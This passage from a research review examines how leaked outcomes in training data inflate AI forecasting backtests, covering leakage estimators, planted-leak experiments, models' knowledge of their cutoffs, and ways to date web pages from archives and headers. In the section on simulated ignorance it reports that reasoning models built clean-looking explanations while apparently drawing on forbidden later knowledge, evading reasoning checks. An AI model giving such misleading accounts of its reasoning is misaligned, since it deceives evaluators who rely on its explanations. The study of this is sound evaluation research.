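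This estimate applies only near the cutoff. Extending it to older questions requires guessing how performance without leaked knowledge would have varied further back. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding tests, the sign of their estimate depended on the curve they fitted. The jump can also understate the inflation, because some outcomes that resolve after the cutoff are practically certain before it, and crawlers may not yet have collected the last few weeks of news.

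Their other estimator needs a clean control, a second model that has not seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score rises by 0.05 from the earlier questions to the later ones, while the control's rises by 0.03. The control's rise reflects recency and changes in difficulty, so the remaining 0.02 is due to leakage. The evaluator can then correct the tested model's score on the earlier questions by adding 0.02.

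The control can be better or worse overall than the tested model, but its knowledge has to become outdated in the same way. A mismatch can distort the leakage estimate. With GPT-5 as the control, Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.020 for Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, which they could not distinguish from zero. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate was 0.055. Small date-limited models such as ChronoGPT and DatedGPT have known cutoffs, but using them as controls would probably cause the same error.

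They also rephrased each question several times and looked for statistical signs of partial recall. This method can at best detect a leak, not measure it, and it misses perfect recall. On real data, the result depended on how they corrected for the model's overconfidence.

### Planting leaks on purpose

To test the estimators against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on the same 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They mixed in short news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, all of which had resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, while the other, the clean twin, was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed.

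DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the documents, and another DeepSeek model checked them. The checking model had to be able to answer the question from the first version but not from the second. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents so they could measure the effect of the number of documents separately from the difficulty of the question.

The leak inflated scores steadily more as the number of planted documents per question rose. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. On questions with no planted documents, the model without planted text scored better by only 0.003, so the planted text had not made the other model a better forecaster in general.

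The gain was larger on harder questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts moved, and the formula then predicted the gain to within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. Its largest errors were on the hardest questions, where the model gained less than predicted, apparently because a model that starts out confidently wrong needs more evidence to change its forecast.

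The researchers then treated the two models as an outside auditor would, looking only at scores before and after the artificial cutoff.

| Measure | Model with planted outcomes | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, before minus after | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The clean twin's jump is within the range of chance, even though learning from the documents without outcomes helped it beat the original model by 0.036 on the same topics. Legitimate knowledge of recent events did not by itself produce a false alarm at the cutoff.

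But the jump in the other model was about twice as large as the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", and the model became more likely to answer "no" even to questions it had read nothing about. This tendency barely affected its forecasts before the cutoff, where few events had happened. After the cutoff, 35.5% of them had, and the tendency made its forecasts worse by 0.028. An auditor who sees only the jump can't tell whether the earlier scores are too good or the later ones too bad. Zhang and Stadie expect this effect to be smaller in ordinary training, where the text is more varied.

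### How many documents a model needs

The experiment suggests that a single document can change a forecast, but it probably overstates the effect of one stray page. The model was trained on about 95 million tokens in total. In a normal corpus of trillions of tokens, one page is a far smaller share of the training data and may appear long before training ends.

The Hubble family of models provides evidence from full pretraining. Wei and colleagues trained these models from scratch after inserting test questions and answers into the training text a known number of times. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results, comparing the accuracy of the version with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, with that of an otherwise identical model trained without the insertions.

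| Copies inserted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The gain from one copy could easily be noise, since the clean model's accuracy varied by up to about 5 points between the groups of questions. With sixteen copies, the effect is clear. The number of copies needed varies between models. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 100 billion tokens, it responded more strongly to a few copies, while a model with 1 billion parameters needed many. Arunkumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues that fits this pattern, which found that memorization grows with model size and roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

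Hubble also made the answers easy to learn, because its inserted text contained the exact test questions with their answers. A misdated news page may mention an outcome only once, in different words from the forecasting question. ChronoGPT's failure to learn the name ChatGPT from a month of coverage also suggests that a small amount of text may teach a model little, but ChronoGPT has only about 1.5 billion parameters. Current commercial models are much larger, which should make them better at retaining rare facts.

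One misdated page is therefore unlikely to matter much in a large corpus. The risk is greater when dozens of sites carry the same article with the same wrong date, or when a whole series is misdated, as with the annual volumes from which TypewriterLM learned about Czechoslovakia. Neither planted-leak experiment tested a single page in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the effect at that scale is still a guess.

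### Leaks in commercial models

Zhang and Stadie also applied their estimators to commercial and open models whose training data they could not inspect. These models had trained on text from the period before their cutoffs, so one would expect some leakage. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their stated cutoffs compared with models from other developers.

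These results don't rule out small leaks, because the smallest effect the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.053 for GPT-5.5 to 0.111 for Kimi K2.6, four to eight times the 0.0135 in the worked example. The method did detect large effects on dated programming problems, where other evidence had already pointed to contamination. It found jumps of 9 percentage points or more for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their respective cutoffs.

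A more sensitive comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with those that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes occurred, so the earlier forecasts could not contain leaks. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same kind of analysis produced jumps as large as 0.048 at dates where no model had a cutoff. The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

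### What misdated text does to the estimates

Both estimators assume that a model has no knowledge of outcomes after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie do not discuss misdated text, so what follows is an inference from their equations. The assumption holds for a corpus frozen at the cutoff. It fails if the developer selected pages from a later crawl by publication date, or kept collecting pages after the stated cutoff.

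Suppose leakage lowers the Brier score by 0.05 on questions just before the cutoff, and misdated pages lower it by 0.02 on questions just after. The score then jumps by only 0.03 at the cutoff, so the evaluator underestimates the leakage by 0.02. Scores on the later questions, which the evaluator regards as clean, are also 0.02 too low. If misdated pages revealed outcomes equally well on both sides of the cutoff, they would add nothing to the jump.

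For an ordinary model, much of the jump should remain, because correctly dated news from before the cutoff far outnumbers misdated pages about later events. Date-limited models are harder to assess because researchers test them on events after the cutoff, where the equations set leakage to zero, so neither estimator would measure leaked knowledge of those events. If such a model is used as the clean control, any outcomes it has learned from misdated text could make the tested model appear cleaner than it is.

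Editors can change a page at any time before its capture, so knowledge leaked through misdated text may decline gradually over months or years. Scores would then be good soon after the cutoff and gradually worse later, much like the effect of recency.

Zhang and Stadie account for uncertain cutoffs by repeating the analysis with different assumed dates. For GPT-5.5, moving the date 30 and 60 days later gave jumps of 0.037 and 0.005, close to the 0.036 and 0.007 that a single cutoff on 1 December would predict. GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts fell by only 0.0015 a month in the months after the cutoff. The decline would probably have been steeper if the model had learned a lot from later text that gradually thinned out. A little late training text could explain the jump of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, but so could noise, given the size of the jumps at other dates without a cutoff.

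Moving the assumed cutoff date can show that it was wrong, but it can't reveal leakage that has no sharp boundary. Zhang and Stadie acknowledge this limit for crawling delays, which thin out the information near the cutoff without moving it. The limit also affected their test of Qwen3.5, whose developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. They placed the boundary at July 2025, probably inside the training period, then moved it by up to 180 days in either direction and never found significant leakage. They point out that the test would have missed leakage spread evenly over the whole period, whichever of those dates they used.

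## What released models know about dates, and tests of situational awareness

Estimating leakage requires knowing a model's cutoff, which some developers state only vaguely. An evaluator might try asking the model, but to answer correctly it would need some *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The only parts of this that matter for backtests are whether the model knows its own cutoff, the current date, and whether an event described to it is in the past or the future.

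A model with this knowledge can score well on a backtest without remembering any outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If an evaluator uses the question in 2025, a model that knows the year and knows that the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another needed no forecasting for this kind of reason.

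Misdated text can spoil a test of situational awareness in two ways. The answer key may be wrong, because the tester marks answers against a stated cutoff that does not match the training data. The model may also learn a wrong timeline from text with false dates. There is good evidence that answer keys are unreliable. The evidence for wrong timelines is weaker, because researchers have found that models confuse dates but have not traced the confusion to misdated text.

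A false date can confuse a model directly only if the model reads it. If a developer stores dates in a separate field, a wrong date changes which pages enter the corpus but not the words on them. But a false date printed at the top of an article becomes part of the training text.

### Asking a model for its cutoff

The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) is a benchmark that tests what models know about themselves, including their training cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 models' own answers about their cutoffs with the developers' dates and with estimates based on the models' knowledge of the news.

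For these estimates, they wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. They tried to keep only questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the exact date of an actor's death. A DeepSeek model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. An algorithm then searched for *breaks*, dates after which a model's average score drops abruptly.

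| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

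The models' own answers were often more than a year too early. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It may have picked up that date from old ChatGPT answers in its training text, though this is only a guess.

A matching answer isn't necessarily a good sign either. Llama 3.3 gave the exact date Meta states, but its knowledge of the news drops three months before then. A test that marks this answer correct may show only that the model can repeat a date its developer trained it to give.

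Testers may also disagree about a model's correct cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 as the stated cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, while another study discussed below uses June.

### Several breaks in one model

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on average for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may first have trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer text. They call such breaks partial cutoffs.

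This explanation of the February 2023 break is doubtful. In their results, at least twelve models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, have a break in that month. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at once. The questions may have become harder after that month, or the developers may share a source of text that covers later events less well. Grok-4 and GPT-4o have no break there, which is some evidence against the questions having become harder.

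The last break in each model is more useful. Of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, 17 had their last break before the month of that cutoff and three had it in the same month. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, Grok-3 and Grok-4 had it after. In the two Grok models it came one or two months later, but GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to contain some information about the seven months after its stated cutoff.

Refusals make the breaks harder to interpret. The benchmark gives refusals a low score, and developers often train models to decline questions about events after a certain date. GPT-4o's only break comes at the end of October 2023, which matches its stated cutoff, but it refused 99% of the questions after that. The break could mark the end of its knowledge or only the date after which OpenAI trained it to decline questions.

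Paleka and colleagues found a hint that the same version of GPT-4o contained information that its answers normally left out. They asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. News of the meeting had come out only on 8 November.

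In a footnote, however, they say they cannot confirm this as a leak. Newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely day. Even if it wasn't guessing, the information might have come from conversations that OpenAI collected after pretraining, so the example isn't evidence of misdated text. A better test would repeat the LLMLagBench questions with the same false cutoff in the prompt, because a model is very unlikely to guess dozens of unpredictable answers.

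### Two versions of the current year

A model's cutoff is fixed, but the current date changes after release, so the model has to infer the date or read it in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the year with a verb-tense probe, which uses phrases such as "In 1960 there", and also asked models for the current year directly. The two methods gave similar results for finished models, but the answers came from different stages of training.

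The year implied by a model's use of tense comes from pretraining, but the year it states depends mostly on the instruction data. Before instruction training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers to ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers removed every instruction example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a single year, 2021.

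They then added a constant to every number between 1000 and 9999 in the instruction data and retrained the model. Six of the eight versions appear below.

| Target year | Year the model stated | Year its verb tenses implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year followed the altered data almost exactly. The tense-implied year moved only for targets that were not too far from the original.

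Changing the year in the prompt had an even more uneven effect. The researchers trained a version of the small OLMo 2 model with the year in its system prompt, then gave it each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger and newer models also failed to change both the stated year and the tenses reliably. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year in the prompt, and its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the best result of any model. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 also always stated the year, but its tenses matched in only 1.1% of cases.

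A model told "Today is 1 May 2022" at the start of a backtest can therefore give the right date when asked and still treat 2023 as the past. The experiment shows that asking for the date is a poor check on whether the model treats that date as the present, but it does not show that this mismatch affects forecasts.

For the same reason, a few misdated web pages in pretraining should have little effect on the year a model states. Wrong years in the instruction data would matter more, since the model learns its answer from that data.

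### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Many backtests tell the model to use nothing it learned after the as-of date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this instruction on three kinds of knowledge. With DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, it worked for 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed. It worked for only 19.2% of questions where a later event that the question did not mention had changed the answer. For example, a model told to answer as of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them had not yet happened.

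Forecasting questions mostly resemble this last group, the causal questions. Reasoning models did better on it, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring about 71% and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. But each question offered two answers, one for each cutoff, so a model could succeed by working out which one the tester wanted. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts built around recalling relevant knowledge, again mostly on causal questions.

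In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) first checked that a model remembered an outcome and then asked for an answer as of an earlier date. In one task, GPT-4o had to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. A prediction within 3% of the real price counted as a leak. An explicit instruction to ignore later information cut the share of predictions that leaked from 86.6% to 7.2%, but it also raised the average distance from human analysts' forecasts from about $72 to $491. The answers given under that instruction were often absurd, so they would be useless for measuring forecasting skill.

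In another task, the model had to give the exact dates of unexpected events. The table shows the share of leaked answers when the prompt included an instruction to ignore later information.

| Model | As-of date 7 days before the event | 30 days before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

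Leakage was highest when the as-of date was close to the event. Liu and colleagues think models have trouble judging whether an event falls before or after a nearby date. This is a problem for backtests, which often use as-of dates in the last weeks before a question resolves. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

ExAnte also has problems with its own dates. Its printed example for this task sets "today" to 28 January 2012 and asks when the Costa Concordia ran aground. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so a correct answer would not reveal anything from after the set date. If the dataset contains many such errors, it has counted some legitimate answers as leaks.

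A third task has a similar weakness. The model has to give facts about a Wikipedia topic, and a fact counts as leaked if it appears in the latest version of the article but not in the version from the as-of date. If an editor added an old fact after that date, the benchmark would wrongly count it as leaked.

### Does the instruction create real ignorance?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used forecasting questions to test the instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They gave nine models 201 questions that resolved before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs and 276 that resolved after the latest. If the instruction worked perfectly, the models should have done about equally well on both groups. It closed 48% of the performance gap between the groups.

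The remaining gap was 0.064 on the Brier scale for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models, or about 0.07 on average. In a comparison with human forecasters, the paper reports a larger gap of 0.13, from 0.11 on the earlier questions to 0.24 on the later ones. It labels these figures as results with the instruction, but they are consistent with its other figures only if they are results without it.

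The human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two groups, so the questions seem about equally difficult. Their similar scores don't rule out recency, the confound that Zhang and Stadie found in before-and-after checks. People had current news for both groups, while the models had good background knowledge only for the earlier one. The instruction also forbade using most of that background, so the models clearly failed to follow it. But part of the gap may come from knowing the events that led up to an outcome rather than the outcome itself.

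Comparing models on identical questions gives more convincing evidence. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On later questions GPT-5.1 was slightly better. The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 had read about the earlier outcomes. Its exact cutoff is uncertain, though, since the paper gives it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

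Reading a model's reasoning would not have revealed most of this. An automatic check found no forbidden reference in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations, yet those models had the larger gap. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable arguments for answers they already know, but did not test this. With only three reasoning models, the difference could also reflect better memory.

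The instruction also worked unevenly across subjects, closing 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage. It is therefore unreliable for forecasting tests, which tend to include many geopolitical questions.

### Fake-date tests

All these results depend on knowing roughly when a model's knowledge ends. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a test that doesn't require this. The researchers give a model economic statistics, a date for "today", and an instruction to use no other knowledge from after some earlier date. They then move "today" and the date of the forecast far beyond the model's release, and change nothing else. A model that follows the instruction should produce the same range of forecasts both times.

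One of their prompts sets "today" to 15 May 2005, forbids using knowledge from after 15 May 2002, gives the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. Kimi K2 answered 5.0%, the actual rate in May 2006, but its explanation cited only patterns from the 1990s. One correct answer proves little, but if the model gave different forecasts when the same figures were paired with a date in the far future, the date must have influenced it.

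None of the tested models passed. A second version of the test also moves the forbidden period, to find out whether models benefit from general background knowledge of the time. Because the models failed the first version too, their failures on the second could come from whatever made them fail the first or from the change of period.

The test doesn't require an accurate cutoff date, so an error in that date can't invalidate it. But failing the test doesn't prove that a model remembered anything. Moving "today" from 2005 to 2035 lengthens the period the model supposedly knows nothing about from three years to 33, and a careful forecaster might reasonably trust the old patterns less. The verb-tense results suggest that some models may also not fully accept the fake date. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that passing wouldn't rule out leakage either.

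### Economic figures from two dates at once

Economic statistics are useful for studying how models confuse dates, because agencies publish a first estimate and then revise it. Economists call each published version a *vintage*. A revised figure resembles an edited web page because it still refers to the same quarter but contains later information. Sometimes the original figure disappears. Paleka and colleagues mention that many databases no longer hold the earnings Enron reported before it restated them.

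Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for US economic growth in past quarters. Sometimes they asked for the first estimate and sometimes for the fully revised figure. They then worked out which mixture of the two published figures best matched its answers for 1980 to 2019:

answer when asked for the revised figure ≈ 0.59 × revised + 0.41 × first

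answer when asked for the first estimate ≈ 0.66 × first + 0.34 × revised

Suppose the first estimate was 2% and the revised figure is 3%. The model would give about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first estimate. A forecaster working at the time would have seen 2%, so even the model's answer for the first estimate includes part of the later revision.

The model was also unsure when figures came out. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it for the latest month available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure was not yet out. In early January 2015, for instance, it treated the December jobs report as available. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, but that month it came out a week later, on 9 January.

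That mistake looks more like reliance on the usual schedule than the effect of a misdated article. Crane and colleagues suggest that the blended growth figures come from training text without clear dates, so a model can't tell which vintage a passage refers to. Gao and colleagues also name missing dates as one possible reason models fail to ignore later knowledge. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested its own.

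Dating facts seems to be difficult for models. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) introduced *TimeStress*, a dataset that tests whether a model can distinguish the period when a fact was true from periods when it was not. The best of 18 models did this without error for only 11% of the facts. Since models make so many errors anyway, a small additional effect of false dates would be hard to detect by testing released models.

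### An experiment with false dates

To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the dates on training documents and leave everything else alone. Van Adrichem and colleagues came fairly close with their altered instruction data, but they shifted all the years inside the text by the same amount, whereas only some documents in misdated web text have wrong dates.

An experiment could use news articles that a crawler copied within days of publication, so that their true dates are known. Researchers would train several small models on the same articles in the same order, varying only the date line at the top of each article. One model would see only correct dates. For others, a random 1%, 5% or 20% of the articles would be dated three years too early. Another model would see no date lines, to test whether missing dates cause the confusion that Crane and colleagues describe. All the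 models would then receive the same instruction training, and the researchers would repeat each run to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Invented events would make the results easier to interpret, because no other text could reveal their true dates. Suppose a fictional mayor resigns in June 2023, but the only articles about it are dated June 2020. The researchers could ask the model when she resigned, then ask it to forecast her future with an as-of date of January 2022. A model that had learned the false date would place the resignation before the as-of date and use it in the forecast. Following the as-of date more strictly would not prevent this, because the model would already be complying with it according to the dates it had learned.

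The effect would probably be strongest for obscure events like this one, because a false date on one article about a famous election would be outnumbered by thousands of correct ones. The researchers could also keep the date lines correct and add later sentences to old articles, as editors do on the web. That would show whether a model dates a sentence by the line at the top of the page or by the events described around it.

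## Dating a page from archive captures, server headers and page metadata

An evaluator who doubts the date on a page can look for other evidence of its age. An archive may hold an older copy, the server may have sent a modification date with the page, and the page's code or address may contain a date.

Archive captures, server headers and page metadata set different limits on a page's date. To show that a page is safe for a backtest, the evaluator needs a latest possible date, which proves that all its text existed by the as-of date. Showing that a page is misdated requires an earliest possible date that proves some of its text is newer than the label. Most dating tools estimate when the page first appeared. That estimate provides neither limit, and it is of little help if an editor has changed the page since.

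### What an archived copy proves

If an archive copied a page on 12 May 2024, all the text in that copy existed by then. The text may be much older, since archives often capture a page long after its publication, as *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) points out. An evaluator can still safely use the copy for any later as-of date, but the delay makes them less likely to find a copy early enough for a given as-of date.

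Archives usually store their copies in WARC files, as does Common Crawl. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, explains that each successful capture has three records: the crawler's request, the server's complete response, and information about the capture. Common Crawl's index gives a *content hash* for each response, a short string computed from the response's bytes. If two captures have the same hash, the server almost certainly sent the same page both times.

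Different hashes are much weaker evidence than matching ones, because a new advertisement changes the hash just as a rewritten article does. *Can Common Crawl Reliably Track Persistent Identifier (PID) Use Over Time?* (Thompson and Tong, 2018) cites estimates that Common Crawl's crawls of April 2014 and April 2017 shared about 7% of their addresses but only 0.8% of their page contents. Roughly nine in ten of the shared addresses had therefore returned different content, though surely not all of those pages had new facts. An evaluator has to compare the extracted text to find real edits.

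Programs can request old copies of a page from most public archives through the Memento protocol, published as RFC 7089 in 2013. Aturban, Klein and colleagues describe the protocol in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*. The program sends the page's address and the date it wants in the Accept-Datetime field. The archive returns a copy, with its capture time in the Memento-Datetime field. The program can also request a TimeMap, which lists all the archive's copies of that page. Other services combine the lists from several archives.

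Archives often return the copy closest to the requested date, even if it is a later one. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, found this behaviour in several archives, including the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Take again the profile of a candidate for governor that a website published in March 2023 and updated in November 2024 with her victory. If the archive has copies only from May 2023 and December 2024, a request for June 2024 returns the December copy, which reveals the result. The evaluator has to check the Memento-Datetime of every copy and, if it is later than the requested date, use the previous copy in the TimeMap.

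### Finding text that an editor added later

Publishers change their pages often enough to make this checking worthwhile. Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues collected news articles over nine months for *The Times They Are A-Changin’*. According to their project page, 165,000 of 600,000 articles changed after publication, and 22% of the changes altered the meaning of the paragraph. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) found that over 75% of the references to web pages in scholarly papers led to content that had changed since the citation. These figures are not leakage rates, because a change may not mention any later event.

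Reporters already compare archived copies by hand. *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (2023) recalls that in 2022 they used the Wayback Machine to examine a US Senate candidate's website, from which his campaign had removed earlier statements on abortion and the 2020 election. An evaluator looking for added text could automate the same comparison:

1. Take the copy of the page that entered the corpus, and list all earlier copies.
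2. Download those copies in their raw form, without the archive's banner and rewritten links.
3. Extract the main text from every copy with the same program, and split it into sentences.
4. For each sentence in the corpus copy, find the earliest copy that contains it.

A sentence was probably added between the first archived copy that contains it and the copy before that. Suppose the archive has copies of a candidate's profile from 20 May 2023, 12 May 2024 and 8 December 2024, all with the same publication date in March 2023. Only the last copy mentions her victory, so that sentence is probably at least 14 months newer than the page's label. If the as-of date is 1 June 2024, the evaluator can use the copy from 12 May. Comparing the copies alone wouldn't show whether the new sentence existed on 1 June, which falls between the last two.

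Binary search can find when text first appeared on a page without opening every archived copy. It checks the middle copy, discards the half that cannot contain the first appearance, and repeats. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes earlier work by Jatowt and colleagues, who broke pages into components and used this method to find the first appearance of each one. SalahEldeen and Nelson used it to find when a link first appeared on a page, and needed fewer than 15 steps even for CNN, which had more than 23,000 copies. Binary search can give the wrong date if an editor removes a sentence and later restores it, because it relies on text staying on the page once it has appeared.

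The comparison can produce false alarms too. A lightly reworded sentence looks new unless the program allows for small differences, and a sentence may be missing from an early copy because a paywall blocked the crawler. A more serious problem is that an archive may have first copied the page after the edit, in which case every copy contains the added sentence and the comparison misses it.

Common Crawl's files are a convenient source of older copies because anyone can download them. Each crawl has an index sorted by address, so a program can find all the addresses two crawls share by reading each index once. An index is less than 200 gigabytes, while the crawl itself can be nearly 100 terabytes. Two crawls three years apart may share few addresses, but searching dozens of crawls improves the chances of finding an older copy, as FineWeb's many repeat captures show.

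### The earliest trace of an address

If no archive has an early copy, traces elsewhere on the web may still show that the address existed. SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool called Carbon Date that reports the earliest date it can find from six sources: the first archived copy, the first tweet containing the address, the first time somebody shortened it with Bitly, Google's crawl date, the first link to it from another page, and the modification date sent by the server. For the Memento project's home page, the tool reported 30 September 2009, the date of the first archived copy. The first tweet came that November, and the server's modification date was in April 2012.

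SalahEldeen and Nelson tested their tool on 1,200 addresses with known dates: 100 from each of ten news, blog and social media sites, 100 popular domains, and 100 pages dated by hand. The tool gave a date for 910 (76%) and the correct day for 393 (33%). Among pages with an estimate, Google's crawl date came closest for 41%, the first tweet for 26%, and archived copies for only 17%, which supports their argument that archives alone aren't enough. The test is old, and Topsy, the search service that supplied the tweets, has since closed.

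However, Carbon Date estimates when a page was first published, while a backtest depends on when its current text was written. A tweet from March 2023 shows that the candidate's profile existed by then, but not that its current text did. Carbon Date would give the page its correct publication date, so the sentence about her victory would pass the filter. Because the tool takes the earliest trace, one false early date also overrides five correct ones. SalahEldeen and Nelson removed archive dates before 1995, which excludes a default such as 1970 but not a false date in 2005.

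### Dates in the page's code

Most corpus builders would start with the date that the publisher put in the page. Barbaresi (2020) describes *htmldate*, a free program that looks for this date in three stages. It first checks the page's header, where publishing systems put labelled dates, then looks for date elements in the rest of the code, and searches the visible text if it still hasn't found a date. A fast mode accepts only precise patterns in the text, while an extensive mode collects every possible date and chooses the most likely one. By default the program returns the original publication date, but a user can ask for the date of the latest update instead.

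The newest results, in htmldate's *Evaluation*, are from June 2026 and cover 1,000 pages, mostly in German. They include precision (the share of extracted dates that are correct) and recall (which falls when a program finds no date). The counts below are approximate and derived from those figures.

| Program | Correct date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive | 903 | 91 | 6 |
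| htmldate, fast | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| articleDateExtractor | 656 | 119 | 225 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |
| date_guesser | 544 | 110 | 346 |

The extensive mode finds 42 more correct dates than the fast mode, but also about 20 more wrong ones. The fast mode is probably better for a backtest, because an evaluator can discard a page with no date but won't notice a wrong date.

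In a November 2023 test, htmldate's extensive mode correctly dated 86.5% of the pages. Part of the improvement in the 2026 run may come from changes to the test, because reviewers corrected some of its reference dates before that run. *From htmldate*, by the developers of the rival program turbohtml, reports that on 200 news pages from one of htmldate's own test sets, htmldate was right 89% of the time and turbohtml 85%.

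All these tests leave out pages without a clear date, so the programs would do worse on the web as a whole. The tests also don't report how many of the wrong dates were too early, the only errors that cause leakage. Such errors can arise when a page gives only a year. According to htmldate's *Find the Publication Date of Web Pages*, the program then fills in a date in the middle of that year, so a page from December 2023 would appear about five months too old.

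Even perfect extraction would not reveal later edits, because the correct answer in these tests is the publication date. The setting for updates helps only if the publisher recorded the update.

Many news sites also put the publication date in a page's address. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* gives the example of a CNN address containing "2017/12/09". Editors can change the text without changing the address, so this date can't show that a page is free of later information. But it can show that the date assigned to a page is too early. Checking the address would have ruled out the 2025 CNN timeline that El Lahib and colleagues' search returned for an as-of date in 2021.

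### Dates from the server

A server can send a Last-Modified header with a page, giving the date the page last changed. If accurate, this header is more useful than a publication date because it gives the latest possible date for the text.

Few pages have an informative Last-Modified header. Thompson found the header on about 17% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2019 crawl, and on the same share of a sample of 69 million pages from autumn 2023. In the later sample, he compared 7.4 million headers with the time of the crawl. The two times were identical for 53% of them and within three seconds of each other for 70%. The servers had apparently built those pages when the crawler requested them, so the header only repeated the capture date. Only 1.3 million headers, about 2% of all the pages in the sample, were dated before 2023.

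In the 2019 crawl, Thompson rejected 0.01% of the headers as unreadable and another 0.1% because their dates were in the future or too far in the past. Such errors were already present in 1997, when Mogul told a web standards mailing list that just over 1% of the server responses in his data had a modification date or a current date in the future, even after he had fixed a bug in his own software.

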